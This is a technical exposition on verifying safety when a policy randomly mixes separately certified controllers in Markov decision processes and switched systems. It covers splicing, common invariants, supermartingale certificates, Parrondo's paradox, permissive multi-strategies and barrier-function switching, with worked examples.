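This kind of splicing has a name in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how systems behave over time. Emerson and Halpern, in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, call a set of paths fusion closed if it contains every splice of its members at a shared state. Suppose one path in a fusion-closed set reaches state s by way of x₁ and continues with y₁, and another reaches s by way of x₂ and continues with y₂. The set then also contains the path that reaches s by way of x₁ and continues with y₂.

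Emerson and Halpern introduce fusion closure in a dispute with the computer scientist Leslie Lamport about how to model programs. Lamport wanted a program's future to depend only on its current state, and he required suffix closure, which means that removing the first state from any path in the set leaves a path that is also in the set. Emerson and Halpern object that this is too weak, because the set may still allow a continuation after one history and forbid it after another that ends in the same state. Fusion closure rules that out. A third condition, limit closure, requires the set to contain an infinite path whenever every finite beginning of that path also begins some path in the set. A set of infinite paths satisfies all three conditions exactly when a fixed list of permitted moves from each state generates it. This equivalence goes back to *Alternative semantics for temporal logics*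 (1983).

For memoryless controllers, the three conditions describe how drawing a controller once at the start of a run differs from drawing one at every step. A single controller fixes which moves are possible in each state, so the set of all runs it could produce, from every state and not only the certified ones, meets all three conditions. A start-of-run draw produces the union of these sets, which is usually not fusion closed. A per-step draw permits every controller's moves in every state, so it produces all the splices. It also produces the runs that keep switching between controllers forever, which limit closure adds.

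Switching controllers preserves avoidance if the new controller is certified from the state where it takes over and stays in control from then on. That is why drawing only in state 0 worked. Each new controller ran until the system returned to state 0, where both certificates apply.

### Computing the reachable set

For memoryless components, a short procedure decides whether a per-step draw can reach a hazard. Write cᵢ(s) for the action of component i in state s, and let R₀ be the set of starting states. Then repeatedly compute

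$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, c_i(s)) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in R_k \text{ and some } i \text{ with } w_i > 0 \,\}.$$

Each round of the search takes every state found so far, looks up the action of every component that can be drawn there, and adds every state those actions can lead to. The search stops when a round adds nothing new. In the two-step example, the sets grow as follows.

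| Round | Always a | Always b | Start-of-run draw | Per-step draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, goal | 0, 2, goal | 0, 1, 2, goal | 0, 1, 2, goal, hazard |

After one round, the two kinds of draw have reached the same states. The states they reach differ in the second round because the start-of-run draw applies only a in state 1 and only b in state 2, while the per-step draw applies both actions in both states.

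Every round except the last adds at least one state, so a system with N states needs at most N rounds. The procedure needs to process each state only once per component. It uses only whether each weight is positive, not its size.

Recording which state and component led to each new state is useful because it lets an engineer trace a hazard back to the splice that causes the failure. Here, one trace shows always-a acting in state 0 and then always-b in state 1, so the engineer knows which controller to change and where. If the procedure stops without finding a hazard, the final set is a common invariant, a set of hazard-free states that no component's action leaves.

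### A cap can fail without any splice

Probability caps also have a weakness that does not depend on new runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) describes a system in which chance sends the agent to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a dangerous one that leads straight to the hazard. Suppose controller A takes the dangerous action only in state 1, and controller B takes it only in state 2. Each fails in half of its runs, so both meet a cap of 50%.

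A policy that follows A in state 1 and B in state 2 always fails, because it uses each controller in the state where that controller fails. Yet each of its runs is also a run of A or of B, so it reaches no states that A and B don't already reach.

If the draw picks A with the same probability w in both states, the failure rate is w/2 + (1−w)/2, which is 50% for every w, so the cap holds. In this example, the failure rate can exceed the cap only when that probability depends on the state, as it would if a learned rule chose the controller.

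Heck and colleagues study shields, filters that sit between an agent and a system and replace unsafe actions with safe ones. They use this example to prove that for any cap strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which every shield that enforces the cap also interferes with some safe policy. A shield observes only one run, but whether the policy meets the cap also depends on what it would have done in other runs.

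The timing of a switch matters for shields too. Heck and colleagues build shields that become more permissive as recorded behaviour accumulates, checking at each update that the new shield still guarantees the cap. The system stays safe if the updates take place between runs, but it may not if they take place at every step, even though every shield in the sequence is safe. In their two-state system, the first shield allows only safe actions. When a run arrives in state 1, an update can permit the dangerous action there, because state 2 is still protected and the total risk is 50%. When a run arrives in state 2 instead, an update can permit the dangerous action there, because state 1 is still protected. The dangerous action is therefore permitted in whichever state the run reaches, and the agent fails every time.

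Splicing can lower a risk as well as raise it. In another small system from the same paper, the agent makes two decisions in a row, each with an option that adds a 10% risk of failure, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. A controller that takes only the first optional risk fails in 19% of runs, and so does one that takes only the second. If the agent picks between these controllers at random at each step, it sometimes takes both optional risks (27.1% failure) and sometimes neither (10%). With a fair coin, the overall failure rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 18.8%, slightly better than either controller. As the odds at each decision shift towards the controller that takes the risk there, the rate approaches 27.1%. Two certificates at 19% are therefore not enough to show whether the mix stays under a 20% cap.

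### What happens to the memory of an idle controller?

Controllers with memory raise a design question that does not come up for memoryless ones. While one controller acts, something has to happen to the memory of the others. There are three simple conventions: freeze an idle memory until the draw next picks its controller, reset it to its initial state, or keep updating it as though its controller were still in charge. If controller i takes action a in state s, the memory mⱼ of any other controller j becomes

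$$m_j' = \begin{cases} m_j & \text{(freeze)} \\ m_j^0 & \text{(reset)} \\ \beta_j(m_j, s, a) & \text{(update)} \end{cases}$$

where mⱼ⁰ is the initial memory state and βⱼ is the controller's own update rule.

None of the three is safest in general. For example, suppose a cart is safe at positions 1 and 2 of a platform and falls off at positions 0 and 3. It starts at position 1. A "shuttle" controller, which can't observe the position, moves the cart one step right, then one step left, and so on. Its memory holds the direction of the next move, starts at "right" and flips at every update. On its own, the shuttle keeps the cart on the platform forever. The table shows what happens when a per-step draw combines the shuttle with each of three other controllers that are also safe on their own.

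| Second controller | Freeze | Reset | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cart where it is | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Returns the cart to position 1 and keeps it there | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| A second copy of the shuttle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

In the first row, freezing the stored direction works because the cart does not move while the shuttle is idle, so it still fits the cart's position. After a reset, the shuttle may restart with "right" at position 2 and drive the cart off the edge. With continuous updating, the stored direction flips while the cart stands still.

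In the second row, the cart is always at position 1 when the shuttle takes over, so the assumption behind a reset holds. A frozen shuttle may still have "left" stored from its last move, and an updated one may have flipped to "left" while the cart waited.

The third row is the oddest because both components are copies of the same certified controller, yet the cart can still fall. Suppose the first copy moves the cart to position 2 and the draw then picks the second copy. If the second copy's memory was frozen while the first acted, its next direction is still "right", and the cart falls. With a fair coin, this happens in the first two steps half of the time. If both memories are updated at every step, they stay identical and the draw makes no difference.

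When the shuttle runs alone, it is always either at position 1 with "right" stored or at position 2 with "left" stored, so the combination "position 2, right" never occurs. Checking each controller's own pairs of system state and memory would therefore miss the failure. A verifier has to apply the reachable-set procedure to combinations (s, m₁, …, mₙ) of the system state and all the memories.

Ten controllers with eight memory states each, in a system with 1,000 states, can produce 1,000 × 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Resetting reduces this to 1,000 × (1 + 10 × 7) = 71,000, because at most one memory can then differ from its initial state. Continuous updating may also leave few combinations reachable, such as only two for the two shuttles, since all the memories follow the same history.

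In Main and Randour's machines, the update rule takes the executed action as an input, so an idle shuttle could be built to flip its memory only when the cart moves. That would fix the first row of the table. But a controller running alone uses only the update rule's entries for its own actions. The entries for other controllers' actions may be arbitrary, and a certificate for the controller alone does not cover them.

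Engineers who switch between controllers of continuous systems face the same choice. In *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*, Paxman and Vinnicombe warn that resetting the new controller to zero, or letting all controllers share one memory, can lead to very poor performance or even instability. They instead compute the incoming controller's memory from the current state of the system. They also show that two controllers without memory can each stabilise a lightly damped oscillator, yet switching between them at badly chosen moments makes the oscillation grow. Resets cannot prevent this because the controllers have no memory. Paxman and Vinnicombe therefore rebuild them with memories that evolve in the same way whichever controller is active, which guarantees stability. Without computed resets, though, the system in their example takes more than 50 seconds to settle.

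Switching rarely can also be enough for stability in that setting. Hespanha and Morse prove in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that switching among stable linear systems preserves stability if the switches are infrequent enough on average, because disturbances then have time to die down between switches. Avoidance has no counterpart to this result, because a single switch in state 1 of the two-step example causes failure no matter how long the system then goes without another.

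### Reaching a goal, but late

Guarantees of eventually reaching a goal hold up better, provided that the certificates cover every state. If every component is memoryless and reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, then a policy that draws a component at each step with fixed weights also reaches the goal with probability 1. The two-step example doesn't meet this condition, because always-b reaches the goal from state 0 but not from state 1.

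To see why, suppose the system has N states and component i has positive weight wᵢ. From any state, component i has a path to the goal of at most N−1 steps. The policy follows that path if it draws component i at every step, which has probability at least wᵢᴺ⁻¹, and the system makes the right moves, which also has positive probability. So, for some q > 0, the policy reaches the goal from any state within N−1 steps with probability at least q. The probability that it has not reached the goal after k(N−1) steps is therefore at most (1−q)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

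The proof requires only one controller that can reach the goal from every state, and the others can do anything. This condition is harder to meet when the controllers have memory, because that one controller must be able to reach the goal from every combination of system state and controller memories that the mix can produce.

The same proof bounds the expected time by (N−1)/q, and q can be very small. For example, suppose two tracks lead to the same goal, each ten steps long. On the first track, action a moves one step forward and action b sends the system to the start of the second track. On the second track, b moves one step forward and a sends the system to the start of the first. Always-a needs 10 steps from the start of the first track. From anywhere on the second track it needs at most 11, one to change tracks and ten to reach the goal. The same holds for always-b with the tracks exchanged,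 so each controller has a certificate that it reaches the goal within 11 steps from every state.

Under a fair coin, each draw has an even chance of moving forward or going to the start of the other track. Let Eₖ be the expected number of remaining steps once the system has made k forward moves on its current track. Then E₁₀ = 0 and, for k below 10,

$$E_k = 1 + \tfrac12 E_{k+1} + \tfrac12 E_0.$$

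Substituting each equation into the one before it gives

$$E_0 = \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^9}\right) + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^{10}}\right) E_0,$$

and therefore E₀ = 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 steps. The policy meets the 11-step deadline in about 0.15% of runs from the start of a track. With tracks of 30 steps the expected time is 2³¹ − 2 steps, which at one step per second is about 68 years.

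Unequal weights shorten the wait. If the draw picks always-a 90% of the time, the expected time from the start of the first ten-step track falls to about 21 steps, which is still twice as long as always-a takes alone.

Mixing the controllers also weakens the logical guarantee, because each controller reaches the goal on every run but the mix does so only with probability 1. If the draws alternated a, b, a, b forever, the system would go back and forth between the tracks and never arrive, though this has probability zero when the draws are random. A switching rule that is not random can produce such a cycle in practice. In *SAC-MoE* (2025), a vehicle policy that switched between two trained policies oscillated at the boundary between their modes and received less reward than one of them did alone.

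### Long-run averages and Parrondo's paradox

Some certificates limit a long-run average, such as energy used per step. Choosing a component at random at each step can move this average outside the range of the components' own averages, as a pair of gambling games shows. Juan Parrondo devised the games to illustrate how random motion can drive a tiny engine, and Harmer and Abbott analysed them in *Parrondo's Paradox* (1999).

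A player wins or loses one unit in every round. In game A the probability of winning is always 0.495. In game B it is 0.095 if the player's capital is a multiple of 3 and 0.745 otherwise. A player who sticks to either game loses money in the long run. But if the player tosses a fair coin before each round to decide which game to play, the capital grows.

The calculation needs only three states, because the odds depend only on the remainder when one divides the capital by 3. Let u be the probability of winning at a multiple of 3 and v the probability elsewhere, and let π₀, π₁ and π₂ be the long-run fractions of rounds that begin with remainder 0, 1 and 2. The capital has remainder 1 after a win from remainder 0 or a loss from remainder 2, and it has remainder 2 after a loss from 0 or a win from 1, so

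$$\pi_1 = u\,\pi_0 + (1-v)\,\pi_2, \qquad \pi_2 = (1-u)\,\pi_0 + v\,\pi_1.$$

Since the three fractions add up to 1, this gives

$$\pi_0 = \frac{1 - v + v^2}{3 - u - 2v + 2uv + v^2}.$$

The long-run probability of winning a round is then uπ₀ + v(1−π₀). For the coin toss, u is 0.295 and v is 0.62, each the average of the two games' values.

| Game | Rounds at a multiple of 3 | Probability of winning | Average gain per round |
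|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 0.4950 | −0.0100 |
| B | 38.4% | 0.4957 | −0.0087 |
| A or B by coin toss | 34.5% | 0.5079 | +0.0157 |

A start-of-run draw between the games would lose 0.0093 per round, the average of the two losses.

Parrondo and Jimenez de Cisneros, in *Paradoxical games and Brownian thermal engines*, explain the reversal by how often the player uses each of game B's two coins, one good and one bad. Game B breaks even if the player uses the bad coin in about 37.7% of its rounds. When game B is played alone, the player's capital returns to multiples of 3 slightly too often, so the player uses the bad coin in 38.4% of rounds. Mixing in rounds of game A disrupts this pattern and lowers the bad coin's share of game B rounds to 34.5%. On average, game A still loses 0.01 per round, but game B now gains about 0.041, which more than offsets the loss.

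The effect depends on the winning probabilities. Harmer and Abbott start with values that make both games fair, then lower each by the same small amount. That amount is 0.005 here, and in their simulations of alternating play the gain disappears when the amount reaches about 0.012.

Allison, Pearce and Abbott, in *State-Space Visualisation and Fractal Properties of Parrondo's Games*, identify the general error in expecting the averages to mix. A per-step draw is a single Markov chain whose transition probabilities are the weighted averages of the components' probabilities. If gᵢ(s) is the expected cost or gain of one step of component i in state s, the long-run average of the mix is

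$$\sum_i w_i \sum_s \pi_{\text{mix}}(s)\, g_i(s),$$

where π_mix(s) is the fraction of time that the mix spends in state s. It is tempting to use each component's own fractions πᵢ(s) instead, which is correct for a start-of-run draw. Under a per-step draw, the components all act in the states to which the mix as a whole leads.

The effect that benefits a gambler can also make a policy exceed a cap that each of its controllers meets. Allison and colleagues give an example with two states, which can be read as a valve that wears a little whenever it opens or closes. Controller A changes the valve's position with probability 1/6 when it is open and 1/2 when it is closed. Controller B does the reverse. Under A the valve is open three quarters of the time, so it changes position in 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 25% of steps, and by symmetry the same is true of B. Both controllers are certified for a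 30% cap on changes. But if a fair draw picks the controller at every step, the probability of a change is 1/3 in either position, so the policy changes the valve's position in 33.3% of steps.

A certified long-run average therefore depends on what the controller does in each state and how often it reaches that state. Those frequencies no longer hold once another controller chooses some of the actions. A cap on the expected cost of every step, in every state, would still hold for the mix if each controller were certified to meet it. The valve controllers could only have been certified in this way for a cap of 50% or more.

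The average can move only so far. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies systems in which every memoryless policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. In these systems, the long-run average of any memoryless policy lies between the lowest and highest averages that deterministic memoryless policies achieve. For a mix, the relevant deterministic policies include hybrids that follow one component in some states and another in others. The valve has two hybrids. Following A when the valve is open and B when it is closed changes the position in 1/6 of steps, and the opposite assignment changes it in 1/2. So no per-step draw between A and B can change the position in more than half of all steps, whatever the odds. With many states there are too many hybrids to list, but linear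 programming can find the worst one without listing them.

Luo and Pappas also treat a case in which the cap still holds. If two deterministic controllers differ in only one state, drawing between them at every step gives a long-run average that always lies between their own averages. The draw matters only when the system visits that state. Until the next visit, the system behaves exactly as it would under the chosen controller, so each stretch between visits is like a short run with its own start-of-run draw.

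The corridor robot has this form, because always-slow and always-fast differ only in the corridor. By the same argument, the robot's chance of ever falling is at most 0.1, its chance under always-fast, whatever odds it uses.

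## What must the controllers share for every random combination to be safe?

Separate certificates can fail when a controller is drawn at random at each step, because each certificate covers only the states that its own controller visits. The fix is a proof that covers every controller's action in every state where that controller might be drawn. Proving that the system avoids unsafe states takes an invariant common to all the controllers, while capping the probability of reaching those states takes a single function that limits the risk from each state under all the controllers.

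### A set that no controller leaves

With cᵢ(s) again standing for the action of component i in state s, a common invariant of n memoryless components is a set I of hazard-free states such that, for every s in I and every i,

$$P(s' \mid s, c_i(s)) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in I.$$

Every combination of the components is certain to avoid the hazards if and only if some common invariant contains all the starting states. A combination is any rule for picking a component at each step, with odds that may be fixed or may depend on the current state or the full history.

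The "if" half follows by induction. The run starts in I. If it is in I after t steps, the next state is also in I, whichever component the rule picks. So the run never leaves I and never reaches a hazard.

For the "only if" half, suppose every combination is safe. Then the even draw, which picks each component with probability 1/n, is safe too. Its reachable set R contains the starting states and no hazard. If component i can take the system from a state in R to s', the even draw can do the same, because it picks i with positive probability. So s' is also in R, and R is a common invariant.

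This half of the proof uses only one policy, so safety under the even draw implies safety under every other combination. So does safety under any draw that gives every component a positive weight. An avoidance proof for odds of 999 to 1 therefore remains valid if retraining changes the odds.

In the two-step example, where the system fails if its two actions differ, {0, 1, goal} is an invariant for always-a and {0, 2, goal} is one for always-b. But the two controllers have no common invariant that contains state 0. Such a set would have to contain state 1, because a leads from 0 to 1, and therefore also the hazard, because b leads from 1 to the hazard.

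Suppose the wrong action in state 1 or 2 returns the system to state 0 instead of causing a failure. Then {0, 1, 2, goal} is a common invariant and every combination is safe, but mixing slows the system. With a fair coin, it takes four steps on average to reach the goal, while either controller alone takes two.

If the system is fixed, an engineer can still modify the controllers. Always-b never enters state 1 when it runs alone, so its certificate stays valid if the engineer changes its action there to a. If the engineer likewise changes always-a's action in state 2 to b, {0, 1, 2, goal} is again a common invariant. The controllers then differ only in state 0, and every combination reaches the goal in two steps.

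The theorem also holds for controllers with memory, provided that the invariant consists of combinations of the system state and all the controllers' memories.

### One function for every controller

A probability cap allows some risk, so a set of safe states is no longer enough. Suppose instead that a function V gives every state a non-negative number, that V is at least 1 on every hazard, and that for every other state s and every component i,

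$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, c_i(s))\, V(s') \le V(s).$$

In other words, V does not increase on average, whichever component acts. Then the probability of ever entering a hazard from a starting state s₀ is at most V(s₀) under every combination.

To see why, suppose the policy picks component i in state s with probability wᵢ. The expected value of V after the step is

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, c_i(s))\, V(s') \le \sum_i w_i V(s) = V(s).$$

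The weights can change at every step without affecting this inequality. If each run stops when it first enters a hazard, the expected value of V after T steps is still at most V(s₀). Since V is at least 1 in the runs that have hit a hazard and never negative in the others, the probability of a hazard within T steps is at most V(s₀). This bound holds for every T, so it holds for the whole run.

For the corridor robot, V can be 1 in the stairwell, 0.1 in the corridor and at the dock, and 0 in the ward. In the corridor, going slow gives an expected next value of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and going fast gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Neither exceeds the corridor's own value of 0.1. The robot therefore falls in at most 10% of runs, even if its rule for choosing speed depends on its whole history.

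In the original two-step example, no common V gives a useful bound. V(0) must be at least V(1), because a leads from 0 to 1, and V(1) must be at least 1, because b leads from 1 to the hazard. V(0) is therefore at least 1, which gives a bound of 100% or more.

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) describe certificates of this type as locally checkable, since a checker needs to examine only one step from each state. Earlier versions could bound the probability of reaching or avoiding certain states, but could only prove that more complex requirements hold with probability 1. Henzinger and colleagues add an automaton to the system's state to track progress on such a requirement, which lets them prove lower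 bounds on the probability of, for example, visiting a region infinitely often.

A common invariant I is the special case where V is 0 inside I and 1 outside it. No component can take the system out of I, so V stays at 0 and the bound is zero for any start in I.

### Checking every combination at once

A standard calculation finds the smallest V that works. In each state of the Markov decision process, keep every action that some component takes there and delete the rest. The policies of the reduced process are exactly the combinations of the components. Value iteration then computes the highest hazard probability that any of these policies can produce. Start with V₀ equal to 1 on hazards and 0 elsewhere. Keep the hazards at 1 and, for every other state, repeat

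$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_i \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, c_i(s))\, V_k(s').$$

After k rounds, Vₖ(s) is the highest possible probability of entering a hazard from s within k steps. As k grows, it rises towards the highest probability over an unlimited run. For the corridor robot, the first round gives 0.1 in the corridor, the second gives 0.1 at the dock, and later rounds change nothing.

The calculation uses only deterministic choices, but its result covers every random choice too. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) note in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that some deterministic memoryless policy attains the maximum in a fully observed finite system. A coin toss between two actions produces the average of their risks, which can't exceed the higher of the two. When a policy has access to only part of the state, deterministic memoryless policies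 may not attain the maximum. In a fully observed system, the maximizing policy often combines actions from different components. In the two-step example, it takes action a in state 0 and action b in state 1, and it always fails.

Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early can produce a bound that is too low. Suppose that at each step a system stays where it is with probability 0.999, and otherwise moves to the hazard or the goal with equal probability. The true risk of reaching the hazard is 50%. After 100 rounds, the computed value is only 4.8%, and each further round adds less than 0.05 percentage points, so the calculation may look finished.

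The conditions on V guard against this mistake because they confirm an upper bound. For this system, V = 0.5 passes because 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.0005 × 1 = 0.5, but V = 0.048 fails. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) build certificates on related principles for all finite Markov decision processes. They proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and added certificate production to Storm, a widely used model checker. Users can therefore check an answer with a verified program instead of trusting the software that computed it.

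Bao and colleagues note that value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, although it often beats general-purpose linear programming on common benchmarks. Linear programming takes polynomial time. The conditions above are all linear, so it can minimise the sum of V over all states subject to them.

### What the worst case costs

For avoidance, checking every combination loses no precision if the policy gives every component a positive weight, because all such policies can reach the same states. For probability caps, the bound for all combinations can be far above a particular policy's failure rate. A robot that goes fast on 30% of its attempts falls in about 3.5% of runs, but the bound is 10%. In the two-step example, a policy that picks always-a with probability 0.01 fails in 1.98% of rounds, but the bound is 100%.

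An engineer who knows a limit on the odds can prove a stronger guarantee. Suppose the robot's probability of going fast may vary from one attempt to the next but never exceeds 0.3. Because the expected next value of V is linear in this probability, the condition on V only has to hold at the two extremes, 0 and 0.3. Setting V to 0.035 in the corridor and at the dock satisfies both. At 0.3, for example, the expected next value is 0.03 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.035 = 0.0349, just under 0.035. The robot's chance of falling is therefore at most 3.5%, however its probability of going fast varies within that range.

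### Deciding in advance which actions to permit

Engineers can instead decide which actions are acceptable in each state before they build any controllers. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute such lists of permitted actions, which they call multi-strategies. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that keeps to it, random or not, meets the requirement whatever the environment does.

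In the running example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may block its way east. The first robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average in the worst case, and going east and then south takes 5. The robot can therefore choose either first move, with any probability, as long as it then continues in the right direction. This multi-strategy forbids only one action, a move back north. If the limit is raised to an average of 16 moves, that action is also acceptable.

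Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty to each forbidden action and look for a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

This is difficult because the permissions in all the states count toward the same limit. In Heck and colleagues' two-state system, for example, permitting both dangerous actions breaks the 50% cap. Avoidance involves no such trade-off, so there is a single most permissive list. It contains every action that is certain to lead to states from which the system can still avoid the hazards.

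Dräger and colleagues use an optimisation method that finds better and better multi-strategies as it runs. An engineer can stop it early and still have a sound multi-strategy, although it may forbid more than necessary.

They also show that a best list may not exist when lists can change at random. Suppose a controller can stay in a state or leave it, and must eventually leave. If the list has any positive probability of forbidding staying at each step, the controller eventually leaves with probability 1. If the list always permits staying, the controller may never leave. The penalty can therefore get as close to zero as one likes without reaching it.

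*Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) goes further and computes the permissions before the system is known. The method starts from the requirement alone and attaches a condition, called a prophecy, to each possible move. The prophecy describes how the system must behave in future for the move to be safe. In the paper's example, a controller has to match the system's output without seeing it first. The controller may output "true" if the system is about to do so, and "false" otherwise. Once engineers have a model of the system, software checks which prophecies the model satisfies and so which moves are allowed.

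For safety requirements, Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that in every system that some controller can keep safe, a controller that makes only allowed moves is correct, and every correct controller makes only allowed moves. The second result doesn't guarantee that a random mix of correct controllers is correct, because it covers only the states that a controller reaches when it runs alone. To mix controllers safely, an engineer has to check each one's moves in all the states that the mix can reach.

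Their prototype scaled better than the standard method on problems with large system models. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025) replaces exact prophecies with formulas learned from examples for a particular class of systems. Its method outperformed earlier ways of building universal controllers whenever the learned formulas were sufficient to construct a solution. Both papers cover requirements that every run must meet, so their results apply to avoidance but not to probability caps.

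### Several risks at once

Some requirements limit several failure probabilities jointly. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a robot may collide, fall or lose communication, and the sum of the three probabilities, each weighted by severity, must stay within a limit. They require every possible policy to meet the limit, since an unknown or hostile component may be making the choices.

In a smaller example, a system can fail in two ways. One action leads to each failure with probability 0.5%, and another leads to them with probabilities 0.9% and 0.1%, so the total risk is 1% either way. Suppose the requirement limits the chance that two independent runs fail in the same way, which is p₁² + p₂² if the two failures have probabilities p₁ and p₂. This chance is 50 in a million for the first action and 82 in a million for the second. Choosing randomly between the actions never makes it higher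 than it is for the worse action, so every random choice meets a limit of 82 in a million or more.

For larger systems, the failure probabilities that policies can produce form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Deterministic memoryless policies produce the corners. If the acceptable region is convex and contains every corner, it contains the whole polytope. But two controllers that act differently in only 20 states have 2²⁰ hybrids to check, more than a million.

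The method that Bao and colleagues study encloses the polytope in a larger shape instead. For chosen weights w₁, …, w_d, a model checker computes an upper bound u on the weighted total risk of any policy:

$$\sum_i w_i p_i \le u.$$

The algorithm cuts away all points that violate this inequality, then picks new weights and repeats. It stops when the remaining shape lies inside the acceptable region, which proves safety, or when it finds a policy outside that region, which disproves it.

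The number of rounds depends on the choice of weights. Suppose the limit is p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1/4 and the current shape allows p₁ up to 3/4 and p₂ up to 1/4. An earlier rule uses ordinary distance from the acceptable region and gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The new "gauge" rule uses how many times larger the region would have to be to contain the shape. Here it gives equal weights, which match the limit on p₁ + p₂ exactly.

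The gauge rule reached a verdict on all 24 test problems, which had four to ten kinds of failure. For the 12 safe systems, it needed 78 queries and 105 seconds in total. The distance rule needed 247 queries and 3,317 seconds, and left two cases undecided. Bao and colleagues created the test problems themselves because no standard set existed, so performance on industrial systems is still unknown. To apply the method to a set of controllers, one would first delete the actions that none of them takes.

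### A quadcopter with 81 controllers

Engineers use the same idea for systems with continuous states, where the shared proof is often a Lyapunov function. This is a measure of error that shrinks as the system moves, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a hovering quadcopter. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network picks one of 81 feedback controllers, which differ in how strongly they correct errors.

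Let the vector z contain the quadcopter's errors in position, speed and related quantities. Under controller i, and leaving aside changes in the planned path, z changes at the rate Aᵢz for some matrix Aᵢ. The proof needs positive definite matrices P and Q with

$$A_i^{\top} P + P A_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for all 81 controllers.}$$

The measure V(z) = zᵀPz then falls under every controller. A switch doesn't change V, because the errors don't jump and all the controllers share the same P. The set of states with V(z) ≤ ρ is therefore a common invariant, if ρ is large enough to absorb the changes in the planned path and small enough to keep every error within its limit. The network can switch controllers arbitrarily often, including at random during training, without the long pauses between switches that Hespanha and Morse's theorem requires.

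Tsai and colleagues also built a second library of 81 controllers with a wider range of strengths. Each controller was stable on its own, but the same calculation failed to find a common P. This does not prove that switching among them is dangerous, since a different kind of certificate might exist.

In simulation under normal conditions, networks using either library flew safely in every test. The network with the certified library also reduced hovering error by 18% compared with a single fixed controller. With a 60-millisecond sensor delay, the network with the certified library stayed safe in all 200 flights, while the network with the second library stayed safe in only 2%. The certificate assumes no delay, so it can't explain this difference by itself. The second library's stronger and weaker corrections may be partly responsible. With a 100-millisecond delay, no policy stayed safe.

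### Restricting when controllers can take over

If the controllers have no common invariant, each controller i may still have its own invariant Iᵢ. Suppose the policy draws only among controllers whose invariants contain the current state. After controller i acts, the system is still in Iᵢ, so at least one controller is always available and the run never reaches a hazard. In the two-step example, the policy can then choose between controllers only in state 0.

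A similar rule works when the safety requirement caps the probability of entering a hazard. Let Vᵢ(s) be the probability that controller i, running alone from state s, ever enters a hazard. If the policy switches from i to j only in states where Vⱼ(s) ≤ Vᵢ(s), its overall risk is at most the starting risk of the first controller it uses. This is because the active controller's V does not rise on average between switches and never rises at a switch. In Heck and colleagues' two-state system, the rule stops the policy from switching to a controller in the state where that controller fails.

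Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, develop such a rule for continuous systems. A barrier function h is positive or zero in a region that a controller can keep the system inside. Several simple regions can together cover a complicated safe area, such as the space around an obstacle. Jiang and Clark prove that the system stays in the union of the regions if three conditions hold:

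- When a controller takes over, its own barrier function is not negative.
- While it is in charge, some available control input satisfies its safety constraint with room to spare.
- The system switches only finitely often in any finite time.

The third condition applies only to systems that run in continuous time, where a controller could otherwise switch back and forth infinitely often within a second and the proof would break down. Jiang and Clark prevent this with two thresholds. In one version, the system may leave a region only when that region's barrier function has fallen to a low value, and may enter another only where the new region's function is above a higher value. Since the system moves at limited speed, it needs a minimum time to get from one threshold to the other.

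This version requires every region to be safe on its own. A more flexible version requires only that each point in the union has at least one usable controller, but it takes longer to verify. For three overlapping circular regions, verification took 463 seconds with the flexible version and 1.1 seconds with the strict one. For a square obstacle surrounded by four simple regions, the times were 49 and 0.16 seconds. A single, more complicated barrier function for the same obstacle took 197 seconds and covered a smaller area.

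### Joining certificates that cover only k steps

Repeating a certificate that covers only k steps does not by itself certify a longer run. The two-memory robot's certificate covers two steps, after which the robot may be in the corridor with its memory set to "fast". The certificate does not cover runs that start from that situation, so anyone who joined copies of it would wrongly conclude that the robot never falls.

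To join certificates correctly, each one has to guarantee where its segment ends. Let Sⱼ be the set of states in which segment j may start. Suppose that from every state in Sⱼ, the controller for that segment has a probability of at most εⱼ of entering a hazard or finishing outside Sⱼ₊₁. Then the probability that something goes wrong in m segments is at most

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-\varepsilon_j) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \varepsilon_j.$$

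If the first segment succeeds, the system is in S₂, where the next certificate applies whatever happened before, so the second segment succeeds with probability at least 1−ε₂. The same reasoning applies to each later segment. Each certificate must hold for every state in its starting set, not just on average, as with the dispatcher who chose a controller by the weather.

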